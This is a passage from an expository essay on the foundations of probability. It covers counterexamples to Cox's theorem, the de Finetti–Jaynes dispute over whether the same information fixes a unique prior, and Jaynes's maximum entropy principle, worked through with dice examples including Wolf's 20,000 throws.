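Another rival rule makes a combination as plausible as its least plausible part. Taking the minimum passes the consistency test that averaging fails, since the picnic gets 0.3 by either calculation. But it still gets 0.3 if the robot learns for certain that the weather will be dry and the train will run, even though the picnic is now more likely.

The rule gives stranger results with suspects. Suppose that exactly one of several people is guilty, that the evidence against each is the same, and that the robot gives "not A" one minus the plausibility of A. With two suspects, each gets 1/2. With three, let each get p. The second suspect is guilty if the first is innocent and the second is the guilty one of the remaining two. The first condition has plausibility 1 − p, and the second, given the first, has plausibility 1/2. The rule takes the smaller of these values, so p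 must equal the smaller of 1 − p and 1/2, and the only solution is 1/2. Adding suspects one at a time and repeating the calculation gives each of them 1/2, even when there are a hundred. The robot then gives plausibility 1/2 to the first suspect being guilty and 1/2 to the guilty person being one of the other 99.

Still, this robot never contradicts itself; it just has three grades of plausibility, which amount to "no", "maybe" and "yes". Halpern (2011) mentions in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in 1999, that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade used the same two rules in 1990 to construct plausibilities that no change of scale turns into probabilities.

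Cox's proof excludes the minimum because it assumes that F is twice differentiable, and the minimum has a sharp corner where its two arguments are equal. This is a poor reason, since nothing seems irrational about a corner. Later versions of the theorem give a better reason by requiring F to be strictly increasing, so that "A and B" always becomes more plausible when A does, unless B would be impossible. The theorem doesn't need F to be differentiable. János Aczél solved the associativity equation without that assumption in 1966, and *The Cox Theorem* also does without continuity, by starting from axioms about the expected values of unknown quantities.

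Requiring F to be strictly increasing rules out the minimum. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) requires only that F never decrease, which allows the minimum, and concludes that the minimum leads to possibility theory, a rival to probability in which "A or B" is as plausible as the more plausible of the two. The example of the suspects is a counterexample to that conclusion. It satisfies all four of the paper's axioms, but "the first suspect did it or someone else did" is certain, while each half has plausibility 1/2. Possibility theory also has to drop the assumption that the plausibility of A determines that of "not A".

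### Is one number enough?

Giving every statement a real number makes any two statements comparable. You must find "there is life on Europa" more plausible than "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", less plausible, or exactly as plausible. Someone could reasonably reply that their evidence doesn't settle which. Jaynes thought that the robot's physical construction practically forces the use of real numbers, since it has to store each plausibility as something like a voltage, but it could store two voltages for each statement. He also saw no possibility of a consistent theory without an equivalent assumption, though Halpern notes that he conceded in an appendix that a theory with incomparable plausibilities might be a reasonable alternative.

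The best-known theory that uses two numbers is the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 says that the coin from the box has two heads. On this theory, your belief that it has two heads is now 0.8 (setting aside what you know about the box), but your belief that it is ordinary is 0, since an unreliable witness gives you no evidence either way. Before the witness spoke, both beliefs were 0. So a belief of 0 that the coin is ordinary can go with a belief of either 0 or 0.8 that it is not, and no function S can give the second belief from the first. The theory therefore rejects a premise of Cox's theorem, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The same is true of the view that scant evidence calls for a range of probabilities.

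Others reject the assumption that every statement is either true or false. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) reports an objection by the philosopher Mark Colyvan that the theorem can fail in domains where "A or not A" does not always hold. Jaynes had limited the robot to true-or-false statements, so the objection restricts the theorem's scope but does not show that it is wrong.

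The premises of Cox's theorem are easy to forget when applying it. One theory of legal proof holds that jurors compare how well the prosecution's and the defence's stories explain the evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that such comparisons are ratios of probabilities. The argument works for jurors who could in principle grade every statement on one scale. A juror who can only say that one story is much better than the other does not meet that condition, and the theorem does not show that they should meet it.

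### Halpern's twelve possibilities

Halpern's own counterexample uses real numbers, a smooth and strictly increasing F, and the usual rule for negation. It shows a gap in an earlier step of Cox's proof, which treats the associativity equation as true for all x, y and z. The robot's consistency requires the equation only for numbers that are the plausibilities of A, of B given A, and of C given both, for some statements A, B and C in the problem, and a finite problem contains only finitely many of these.

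He constructed a problem with twelve possibilities in four groups of three. The plausibilities are ordinary probabilities, apart from one tiny change. Multiplication would give these results, one in each group:

3/5 × 5/11 = 3/11

5/11 × 11/19 = 5/19

3/11 × 11/19 = 3/19

3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19

In the last group, Halpern moved a little weight from one possibility to another, so that combining 3/5 with 5/19 gives slightly less than 3/19. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 then gives 3/19 if the first two are combined first, and slightly less if the last two are. The robot never runs into this contradiction, because no statements in the problem require it to combine those three numbers. Halpern proved that no change of scale turns the robot's plausibilities into probabilities.

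Jeff Paris had noticed the gap in 1994 and filled it with an extra assumption. He assumed that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, the robot has to combine some three plausibilities arbitrarily close to them. He admitted that this assumption was not very appealing, and it requires infinitely many possibilities. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* points out that this form of the theorem does not apply even to a roll of two dice. This is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted that every calculation start from a finite set of possibilities.

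The most natural repair is to require the same F for every problem. Suppose an urn holds 19 balls, of which 11 are red, 5 are red and large, and 3 are red, large and striped. A robot using Halpern's F would have to combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and would get two different plausibilities for drawing a large, red, striped ball. Jaynes seems to have taken a single F for granted, which was justified because he was designing one robot for all purposes. The assumption is harder to justify for someone who cares about only one finite question.

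Halpern points out that this repair also excludes any notion of belief with only a few grades. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) uses such a notion, with four levels of reliability and no numbers, and the repaired theorem gives its defenders no reason to abandon it.

Other derivations start from different premises. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) reverses Cox's order, first deriving the sum rule from the associativity of "or" and then the product rule from the way "and" distributes over "or". *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) assumes only that a theory of plausibility keeps certain properties of ordinary logic, and derives that plausibilities correspond, in the same order, to probabilities that are rational numbers. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, surveyed several sets of sufficient assumptions and judged them all rather strong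 and arguably not natural. But he had never argued for abandoning probability. He wrote that his counterexample implied "not much" about using probability, and he suspected that any plausibilities satisfying Cox's original assumptions must be close to probabilities on some scale.

Many people who use the theorem omit these complications. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for example, presents probability as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truth, provided that degrees of plausibility are real numbers, they agree with ordinary logic, and reasoning is consistent. Halpern's counterexample with twelve possibilities satisfies all three conditions if consistency is required only within that problem.

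### Losing money for certain

Ramsey and de Finetti had defended the same rules with bets. If you will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails, a bookmaker can sell you both and make 20 cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that anyone whose betting prices break the sum rule is vulnerable to one, and a similar argument with bets that are called off if a condition fails supports the product rule. The argument works in finite problems and would catch the discrepancy in Halpern's example. But it assumes that you will take any number of bets at your stated prices, and that the price of two tickets together is the sum of their separate prices. *Not Bayes* objects that such assumptions already contain the rules they are meant to justify. Betting prices also depend on how much people like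 money or risk, so the argument bears more on rational action than on what evidence supports. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a thesis on expert systems, prefers Cox's proof because it doesn't involve bets or payoffs.

### No starting values

Cox's theorem determines how probabilities must relate to one another but supplies no priors, so a subjective Bayesian can accept all of it. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) criticizes both Cox's axioms and Kolmogorov's for this omission. Jaynes hoped to derive priors from the parts of his consistency requirement that Cox's proof doesn't use, above all the demand that the robot assign the same plausibilities whenever it has the same knowledge.

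## Should two people with the same information assign the same probabilities?

Ruth and Martin watch a stranger toss a coin three times, and it lands heads every time. They know nothing else about the coin. Ruth assigns a probability of 0.80 to heads on the next toss, and Martin assigns 0.57.

Neither of them has broken the sum rule or the product rule. After n tosses with h heads, each uses the formula

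P(heads next) = (h + k) / (n + 2k)

which amounts to pretending to have seen k heads and k tails before the first toss. Ruth's k is 1, so she gets 4/5. Martin's k is 10, so he gets 13/23. Ruth began by treating every long-run share of heads as equally likely, while Martin thought that shares near one half were much more likely than extreme ones.

De Finetti and Jaynes would agree that the probability someone assigns to a coin landing heads is not a property of the coin. But if two people with the same information assigned different probabilities, de Finetti would accept both, while Jaynes would say that at least one was wrong.

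### The case for leaving priors to the person

De Finetti thought objective probability was a superstition, like belief in fairies and witches. *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, by Titelbaum and Kopec, quotes a 1972 preface in which he hoped to free science from the "strange superstitious prejudice" that people should replace their own feelings of probability with something objective. He could defend the sum and product rules by pointing out that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them, but a bookmaker can't take money from Martin just because he prefers 10 to 1. The philosopher de Canson describes a radical version of this position, on which people ought to be perfect logicians but have no other rational obligations.

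Savage's opponents held that one statement can partly imply another, and that reasonable people cannot disagree about partial implication, just as they cannot disagree about ordinary implication. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage conceded that he had no strong argument against this view, but he insisted that until somebody demonstrated it, we should expect that reasoning will sometimes leave people in disagreement.

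Subjective Bayesians add that evidence usually brings people's probabilities closer together. If the coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, Ruth's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.700 and Martin's is 0.696. Such convergence explains much scientific agreement without a uniquely correct prior. But Ruth and Martin converge only because they already agree about how the tosses bear on the question and neither began by ruling out a share of heads near 0.7. Convergence also takes time, and the philosopher John Earman objected that agreement in the long run can't explain why scientists so often agree about the evidence they have now.

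### Subjective in one sense, objective in another

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes called a prior "subjective" because it describes information, but he wanted it to be "objective" in the sense that it doesn't depend on who uses it. De Finetti's comparison with fairies is an argument against probabilities that exist in the world, which Jaynes also rejected, but not against a number that everyone with the same information ought to reach. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) makes the related criticism that de Finetti looked for objectivity only outside belief, in a reality that nobody has yet interpreted.

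Jaynes thought a competent engineer's opinion of a machine's reliability could be as good as anything learned from a random experiment, if the engineer had worked out the stresses and the rate of wear. But then a statistical analysis should use the stresses and the wear rather than the engineer's confidence.

Martin faces the same demand. If he is slow to change his mind because he has handled thousands of coins and found almost all of them balanced, he has information that Ruth lacks, and the case is no counterexample to Jaynes. If he has no reason for choosing 10, it is hard to see why anyone else should take his 0.57 seriously. Ruth would also have to justify choosing 1, and finding it natural does not give her information about the coin.

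Statisticians have disagreed about this too. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, urged them to trust formal methods for choosing priors and warned against casual ones. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, called the search for the objective prior fruitless and argued that likelihoods are subjective too. Jaynes had hoped to make priors as impersonal as likelihoods, but if Fienberg is right, that may not be very impersonal. For instance, Ruth and Martin both assume that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, but someone who suspects the stranger of controlling the coin would not.

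Jaynes later broke with de Finetti largely over infinite sets, which were his main complaint about de Finetti in the preface to his textbook. His example was the probability that an integer is even. If we count through the integers in the usual order, the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If we take two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every integer still appears exactly once, but the share approaches 1/3. Jaynes concluded that the question has no answer until somebody specifies the order. De Finetti was willing to assign probabilities to the infinite set directly, even if each integer had probability 0 while all of them together had probability 1. So Jaynes held that information fixes a probability only when the question is completely stated.

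### One reasoner or two

Jaynes's 1968 paper contains two versions of the principle he called the basic desideratum. In his criticism of Savage, he requires two people who know the same relevant things to start from the same prior. His formal statement requires us to use the same prior in two problems if we know the same things about each. He thought it psychologically impossible to quarrel with the formal version.

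He may have been right about that, but the formal version could apply to a single person who faces two problems. If Ruth uses a k of 1 for every unfamiliar coin and Martin always uses 10, both satisfy it and still disagree with each other.

The one-person version does rule out some probability assignments. Suppose Martin had given heads a probability of 0.6 before the first toss. He knew of nothing that distinguished the two faces, so if he swapped their names he would face an equivalent problem. He would then have to give the other face 0.6 as well, and the two probabilities would add up to 1.2. He therefore has to start at 0.5. Jaynes built his symmetry methods on arguments of this kind. But swapping the faces has no effect on k, so this symmetry doesn't determine how fast Martin should learn.

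The textbook states the principle as a rule for a single robot, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between the two versions. If one engineer built a robot with a k of 1 and another built one with a k of 10, both robots would obey the principle. To show that the two robots should agree, Jaynes needs the further premise that only one program is reasonable, which subjective Bayesians deny.

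### Information that can be tested

To find one reasonable program, Jaynes first had to define the kind of information it could use. He called information testable if there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed prior agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, since any prior that gives positive probability to values of 6 or more disagrees with it. A report of the average value of some function of the quantity in earlier measurements is also testable.

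Another of his examples comes from Laplace, who estimated the mass of Saturn at 1/3512 of the sun's and gave odds of 11,000 to 1 that the error was less than one percent. A prior agrees with Laplace if it puts about 99.99 percent of its probability within one percent of his estimate.

In another of Jaynes's examples, we learn that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100. This is relevant if Jones is a good judge of such things, but no procedure can decide whether a given prior agrees with it.

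Even testable information may agree with many priors. In Jaynes's fourth example, the information is that the quantity has at least a 90 percent probability of being greater than 10. Priors that give such values a probability of 90 percent or 99 percent both agree with this, and Jaynes admitted that it was not clear how the statement could lead to a unique prior. He therefore needed a second rule to choose among the priors that agree with the information. His main candidate was maximum entropy, which picks the prior that is in a certain sense the most spread out.

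The information about Jones is harder to use. We could treat his pleasure as data. If he is twice as likely to be pleased when the quantity is greater than 100 than when it isn't, Bayes's theorem doubles the odds that it is. But the factor of two is a judgment about Jones, and someone else who knows him equally well might make it three. We could instead leave Jones out, but Jaynes's robot is supposed never to ignore relevant evidence. For the time being, Jaynes restricted himself to testable information and hoped that other people would find principles for the rest.

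Much of what people know is like the remark about Jones. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, take an example from Keynes, who pointed out that a stranger could use Post Office statistics to estimate the probability that Keynes would post a letter without a stamp. Keynes knew his own habits, so the statistics had little bearing for him. Jon Williamson (not Timothy Williamson, who appeared earlier) suggested in 2005 that if Keynes knows he is more scatterbrained than most people, his probability of having forgotten the stamp should lie between the Post Office average and 1. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan reply that this gives a range, while Jaynes's principle requires a single number.

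### Do two people ever have the same information?

People who see the same data often have different information. Suppose that two people each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a bridge is unsafe, and then both read in the newspaper that it is. One thinks that the paper would print this story with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, and ends up at 0.9. The other knows that the paper's owner runs a rival ferry, and thinks that the paper mostly attacks sound bridges. This reader puts the two probabilities at 0.2 and 0.6, and ends up at 0.25. The same story has moved them in opposite directions, though neither has reasoned badly. Jaynes discussed cases like this in his textbook. They are consistent with his principle that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, because the two readers knew different things about the newspaper.

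If every disagreement is taken to show that the information differed, this defence protects the principle only by making it impossible to refute. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan make this objection with an example about curves. Suppose two scientists think simpler theories deserve higher priors, and are choosing between a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic. One assigns priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, leaving the rest for more complicated curves. The other assigns about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09. Both sets of priors fit their shared belief. If "the same information" means only that belief, it has led to different priors. If it also includes the exact rule for turning simplicity into numbers, the scientists must agree, but only because the prior was already part of the information.

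Fuchs and Stacey (2025) report a similar argument from physics in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*. QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that takes quantum states to be an individual's degrees of belief, in de Finetti's sense. The physicist Markus Mueller objected that the difference between de Finetti's view and Jaynes's seemed artificial. He argued that if we fix everything about a person's background, including their memories and all their earlier probability assignments, there should be one right probability for what they will experience next, because they must assign some probability and have nothing else to go on.

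Fuchs and Stacey answer that nobody has such a complete background, because a person's beliefs are always unfinished and every probability involves a leap of faith. This seems true of people, but Mueller could say that he is describing an ideal. A more direct reply is that Mueller has put the earlier probability assignments into the background. Ruth's background then includes her k of 1, so it leads to 0.80, which de Finetti could accept. Ruth must assign *some* probability, but it doesn't follow that there is only one she may assign.

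### Whether evidence has a strength of its own

Philosophers debate this problem as the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence allows only one rational response. Permissivists deny it. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* distinguishes extreme permissivists, who think the same evidence can allow one person to believe a hypothesis and another to believe its negation, from those who hold a milder and very popular view, that the evidence can allow only different degrees of belief. Ruth and Martin both expect heads, so the milder view is enough to defend their different probabilities, and Jaynes has to refute it.

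Roger White's best-known argument is about the extreme case, where the same evidence allows rational people to reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a rational juror to reach either verdict. Then we might expect rational jurors to split about evenly, so about half of them would be wrong, and a juror who studied the evidence would do no better than one who tossed a coin.

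Titelbaum and Kopec deny that the jurors would split evenly, just as a bin with at least one red jellybean and at least one green one need not be half red. They imagine ten people in a room who reason differently from the same evidence. On each question, nine reach the truth and one goes wrong, but nobody can predict which one. Each person is right 90 percent of the time, so each has good reason to trust their own method. If you learn that a particular person in the room disagrees with you, one of you must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should drop from 90 percent to 50. If you hear from everyone, you should side with the majority.

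The example is an answer to White, since the methods differ and all of them are reliable, but I think it gives less support to permissivism about ideal reasoners.

Everyone in the room has the same evidence, so an ideal reasoner could apply all ten methods to it and take the majority answer, which would be more accurate than any one of them. An objectivist can say that this combined method is the only rational one, and that people disagree only because they fall short of it.

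Titelbaum and Kopec also think that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a method of reasoning, except perhaps where it proves or refutes the hypothesis. For a subjective Bayesian, that method is the prior a person holds before any evidence. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* defends the opposite view, that reason alone determines a single correct number P(A|B) once we have defined A and B.

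Titelbaum's argument against such a number uses the word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if somebody examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined after 2030 will be blue. Nearly everyone expects them to be green, and so treats "green" as a better category than "grue". We can't have learned this from the emeralds, because we need to prefer one category before we can tell what the emeralds are evidence for. Titelbaum concludes that we must either know by pure reason which categories to prefer, or be unable to tell what our evidence supports, or give up the idea that evidence has a fixed strength of its own. He chooses the last. An objectivist can appeal to pure reason instead, which is plausible for "grue" but much less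 plausible for Ruth's 1 and Martin's 10.

Richard Pettigrew gives permissivists a different reason in *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), based on people's attitudes to the risk of being wrong. Suppose we measure the error of a prediction by its squared distance from the truth. Ruth's 0.80 has an error of 0.04 if the next toss is heads and 0.64 if it is tails. Martin's 0.57 has an error of 0.19 or 0.32. Martin has limited his worst case, while Ruth has accepted a bigger risk for the chance of being nearly right. If both attitudes are reasonable, both probabilities may be too, since Ruth and Martin can differ in their attitudes to risk while having the same information about the coin. Jaynes would probably have answered that risk matters when we decide what to do, but not when we work out what the evidence supports.

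Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, also defend uniqueness. They argue that we call people rational partly to mark them as people whose opinions we should adopt, which makes little sense if rational people can differ on the same evidence. Ginger Schultheis has argued that a permissivist who isn't sure where the permitted range ends shouldn't stay near its edge. If the range for three heads runs from about 0.55 to about 0.80, Ruth might be just outside it, while 0.70 would be safe. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, replies that permissivists can block this argument, and that its success depends on whether people should be certain that their own degrees of belief are rational. In *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support*, Forrester complains that permissivists look for single counterexamples and don't explain which evidence allows more than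 one response. It is fair to ask them for that explanation, since hardly anyone denies that 0.55 is required for a coin drawn fairly from the box of ten.

### An objective Bayesian who gave up uniqueness

In 2005, Jon Williamson wrote that two people with the same background knowledge must adopt the same probabilities. He has since changed his mind, and *Objective Bayesianism* lists the rejection of this idea among the distinctive features of his account. The account has three requirements. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. They should fall within the range of chances that the evidence leaves open. Otherwise they should be as noncommittal as possible, and go near 0 or 1 only when the other two requirements force them to. If you know that a coin has either a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of heads, the second requirement allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and the third brings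 it to 0.5. Jaynes would have objected to the use of chances, but the rest of the account is close to his own program.

However, there is not always a most noncommittal probability. If you know only that the chance of heads is greater than one half, your probability should be above 0.5 but as close to it as possible. No number fits that description, since 0.501 is closer than 0.51 and 0.5001 is closer still. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, notes a similar difficulty in richer logical languages, where there may be no unique best distribution.

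Impersonal rules can also disagree with each other. *Invariant Equivocation* compares Williamson's rule with the philosopher George Masterton's. Williamson chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence, while Masterton in effect takes the average of them all. Given the same evidence that the chance of heads is between 0.7 and 0.9, Williamson's rule gives 0.7, the value nearest to an even chance, and Masterton's gives 0.8. Jaynes recommended maximum entropy partly because it was impersonal, but Masterton's rule is impersonal too, so Jaynes needed some other reason to prefer maximum entropy.

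## Assigning probabilities from partial information: maximum entropy

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes posed a puzzle about a die. Someone has thrown it many times and reports only the average score, 4.5. A fair die would average about 3.5. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

Jaynes took the report to mean that the expected score, the sum of each face's number times its probability, is 4.5. That makes the information testable, but many distributions agree with it. We could give probability 1/2 each to 4 and 5, or 0.3 to 1 and 0.7 to 6, or 1/4 to each of 3, 4, 5 and 6. All of these rule out a 2, which nothing in the report justifies. Jaynes wanted to choose the distribution that fits the report while otherwise assuming as little as possible, so he needed a way to measure how much we assume by choosing a given distribution.

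### Measuring uncertainty

To assign probabilities from partial information, Jaynes drew on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and thought it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation.

Shannon looked for a number H that would measure how uncertain someone is about an outcome, given their probabilities. He set three conditions. A tiny change in the probabilities should change H only slightly. If the outcomes are equally probable, H should be greater when there are more of them. H should also be the same whether we learn the outcome all at once or in stages, so it should equal the uncertainty about the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

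These conditions leave only one formula, apart from the choice of units. Drawing a card from a pack of 52 amounts to drawing one of four suits and then one of thirteen ranks, so the uncertainty for 52 equal possibilities must be the sum of the uncertainties for 4 and for 13. The logarithm is the only increasing function that turns products into sums in this way. For unequal probabilities, imagine a bag with three red tickets, two white and one blue. Our uncertainty about which ticket someone will draw is log 6. If we learn the colour first, the remaining uncertainty is log 3 for red, log 2 for white and zero for blue, so

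log 6 = H(colour) + 1/2 log 3 + 1/3 log 2

and therefore

H(colour) = 1/2 log 2 + 1/3 log 3 + 1/6 log 6

Each term is a probability multiplied by the logarithm of one over that probability. In general,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Shannon called this quantity entropy. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.58 bits, and a certain outcome 0.

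Jaynes's maximum entropy rule is to choose, among the distributions that fit our information, the one with the greatest entropy, H. He thought that if we chose any other, we would be assuming knowledge we don't have. Shannon's theorem gives us a measure of uncertainty if we accept its three conditions, but it doesn't show that we ought to be as uncertain as our information allows.

The choice of measure also affects the answer. We could instead call a distribution more uncertain when the sum of the squares of its probabilities is smaller. This measure meets Shannon's first two conditions but not the one about stages. If the expected score of a die is 5, minimizing the sum of squares gives the scores 1 to 6 probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so it rules out 1 and 2 even though the only evidence is an average. Maximum entropy never gives a possibility probability 0 unless the information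 excludes it, because raising a probability slightly above zero always adds more entropy than is lost by adjusting the other probabilities.

### Solving for the die

If the six probabilities could vary freely, we would find the maximum of H where a small change in any of them has no effect on H, which means setting each derivative to zero. But the probabilities have to add up to 1 and give an expected score of 4.5, so we can't change one without changing others. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange found a way around this. We add each constraint to H, multiplied by an unknown number, and then treat the probabilities as free:

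L = H + μ(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆ − 1) + λ(p₁ + 2p₂ + … + 6p₆ − 4.5)

Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of face i to zero, with natural logarithms, gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λi = 0

The logarithm of the probability therefore rises by the same amount, λ, from each face to the next. The probabilities themselves are

pᵢ = e^(λi) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)

Dividing by Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

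A small shift of probability between faces shows why the solution has this form. Moving the same small amount from each of faces 1 and 3 to face 2 leaves the total and the expected score unchanged. At the maximum, neither this shift nor its reverse can increase H, so p₂/p₁ must equal p₃/p₂. The same argument applies to any three neighbouring faces, so each face must be more probable than the one before by a constant factor.

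We can find the factor by trial. A factor of 1 gives every face 1/6 and an expected score of 3.5. A factor of 1.4 gives 4.42, and 1.5 gives 4.58. An expected score of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449, which makes λ about 0.371. The probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2 bits for the one that gives 1/4 to each of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

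The same method works with any number of averages. Each one adds a term to the exponent, with its own multiplier.

The weak point of the puzzle is the step from an average of past throws to an expected score. If someone throws the die once and gets a 6, the average so far is 6, and the only distribution with an expected score of 6 makes another 6 certain. Nobody should accept that conclusion. Treating the average as the expected score is reasonable only after many throws, and even then it is a separate rule that doesn't follow from maximum entropy. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* argues that Jaynes's justification for the rule is unsatisfactory, and *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) works through fifteen dice problems to find out when it is appropriate. It is also odd to throw a die a thousand times and write down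 only the average. The rule is more useful where an average is all we can measure, as with the energy of the molecules in a gas.

### Counting the ways

Jaynes's second argument for the rule is based on counting the sequences of throws that fit the report, and it doesn't depend on what entropy means.

Suppose four throws of a die averaged 4.5, so they added up to 18. Eighty sequences have this total. The numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 can come in 24 different orders, while two 4s and two 5s can come in only 6. Across all 80 sequences, 6 makes up 31 percent of the throws and 5 makes up 26 percent, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 make up 19, 12.5, 7.5 and just under 4 percent respectively. These shares are already close to the maximum entropy probabilities.

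They get closer as the number of throws grows. If M throws produce m₁ ones, m₂ twos and so on, the number of orders in which this can happen is

W = M! / (m₁! m₂! … m₆!)

When M is large, log W divided by M approaches the entropy of the shares m₁/M, m₂/M and so on. The shares that can arise in the most ways are therefore those with the greatest entropy. Jaynes showed that, using natural logarithms, shares with entropy H can arise in roughly e^(M(H − H′)) times as many ways as shares with entropy H′.

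This ratio grows very fast with the number of throws. A distribution that gives 6 a share of 0.5 and every other face 0.1 also averages 4.5, but its entropy is about 1.498, compared with about 1.614 for the maximum entropy solution. In 100 throws, the maximum entropy shares can arise in about 100,000 times as many ways, and in 1,000 throws about 10⁵⁰ times as many.

Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a related theorem about probabilities. Suppose the throws are independent and follow the same known distribution, and we then learn their average. As the number of throws grows, the probabilities for any one throw approach the starting distribution multiplied by an exponential factor like the one above. For a fair die, this limit is the maximum entropy solution.

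But the theorem needs the starting distribution, and the counting argument assumes one. A set of shares that can arise in more ways is more probable only if the individual sequences are about equally probable, as they are for a fair die. So the probabilities from 0.054 to 0.347 are right for a fair die whose throws averaged 4.5 by an enormous coincidence. Anyone who heard that a thousand throws had averaged 4.5 would instead conclude that the die was loaded, and the shares would then depend on how it was loaded. Jaynes himself criticized people who assume that the possible sequences of tosses of an unfamiliar coin are about equally probable.

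### Mr. A and Mr. B

Critics asked why a state of ignorance should tell us anything about frequencies. Jaynes conceded that the counting argument can't prove that the maximum entropy distribution will appear in an experiment, because people with different information will get different distributions. He imagined two observers, Mr. A, who knows the averages of certain quantities, and Mr. B, who knows the same averages and one more.

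Suppose Mr. A knows only that the die's expected score is 4.5, while Mr. B also knows that half of the throws are 6s. Mr. A gives 6 a probability of 0.347. Mr. B gives it 0.5, and the other five faces must then have an average score of 3, so he gives each of them 0.1. The entropy of his distribution is 2.16 bits, compared with 2.33 for Mr. A's. If Mr. B had learned instead that 34.7 percent of the throws were 6s, he would have assigned the same probabilities as Mr. A, who already predicted that frequency. If he had been told that 80 percent were 6s, no probabilities could have satisfied both constraints, because the average would have to be at least 5.

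When the two men watch the die, Mr. A's prediction for 6s will fail. Mr. B's other predictions may fail too, since there may be something else about the die that he doesn't know. Jaynes therefore claimed only that if the calculation includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment, the maximum entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to appear. If the results keep disagreeing with it, some constraint is missing, and the way they disagree is a clue to what it is.

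In 1978 Jaynes tested this on real data. Rudolf Wolf, a Swiss astronomer, had thrown a die 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and recorded every result. The average was 3.5983. Jaynes calculated the maximum entropy probabilities first from this average alone, then from the average and the share of throws that landed on 3 or 4.

| Face | Wolf's share | From the average | From the average and the share of 3s and 4s |
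|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.193 |

With the average alone, the calculation predicts about 3,380 fours, but Wolf got 2,841. Chance would hardly ever produce so large a gap. Jaynes suggested that the maker had cut the die slightly too long between the 3 and 4 faces, making it less likely to land on either one. He thought the average was above 3.5 because hollowing out six pips makes the 6 side lighter. Adding a constraint for the extra length makes the fit much better. Jaynes already knew the frequencies when he chose this second constraint, so he had explained the data, not predicted them. Still, the failure of the simpler calculation led him to look at the die's shape.

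Jaynes thought the same thing had happened on a larger scale in physics. Around 1900, the methods of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which Jaynes read as maximum entropy, predicted the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, a central idea of quantum theory. In Jaynes's view, the rule is therefore most useful when its predictions fail. But physicists could learn from Gibbs's failed predictions only that something was missing, and they needed decades of other work to find out what.

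Jaynes's claim is also hard to refute because it requires us to include every operative constraint. Five suitable averages are enough to fix the frequencies of all six faces, so any frequencies will agree with maximum entropy if we add enough constraints. A defender of the claim can always blame a failed prediction on an overlooked constraint.

Jaynes replied that ordinary probability models are in the same position. If we assume that a coin's tosses are independent and that each has probability p of heads, we predict that the share of heads will approach p. If it doesn't, we conclude that the assumptions were wrong. He derived this same model from maximum entropy by considering all possible sequences of n tosses and requiring only that the expected number of heads be np. This gives each sequence with r heads the probability p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r), as if the tosses were independent. He concluded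 that maximum entropy probabilities have "just as much and just as little correspondence with frequencies" as any others.

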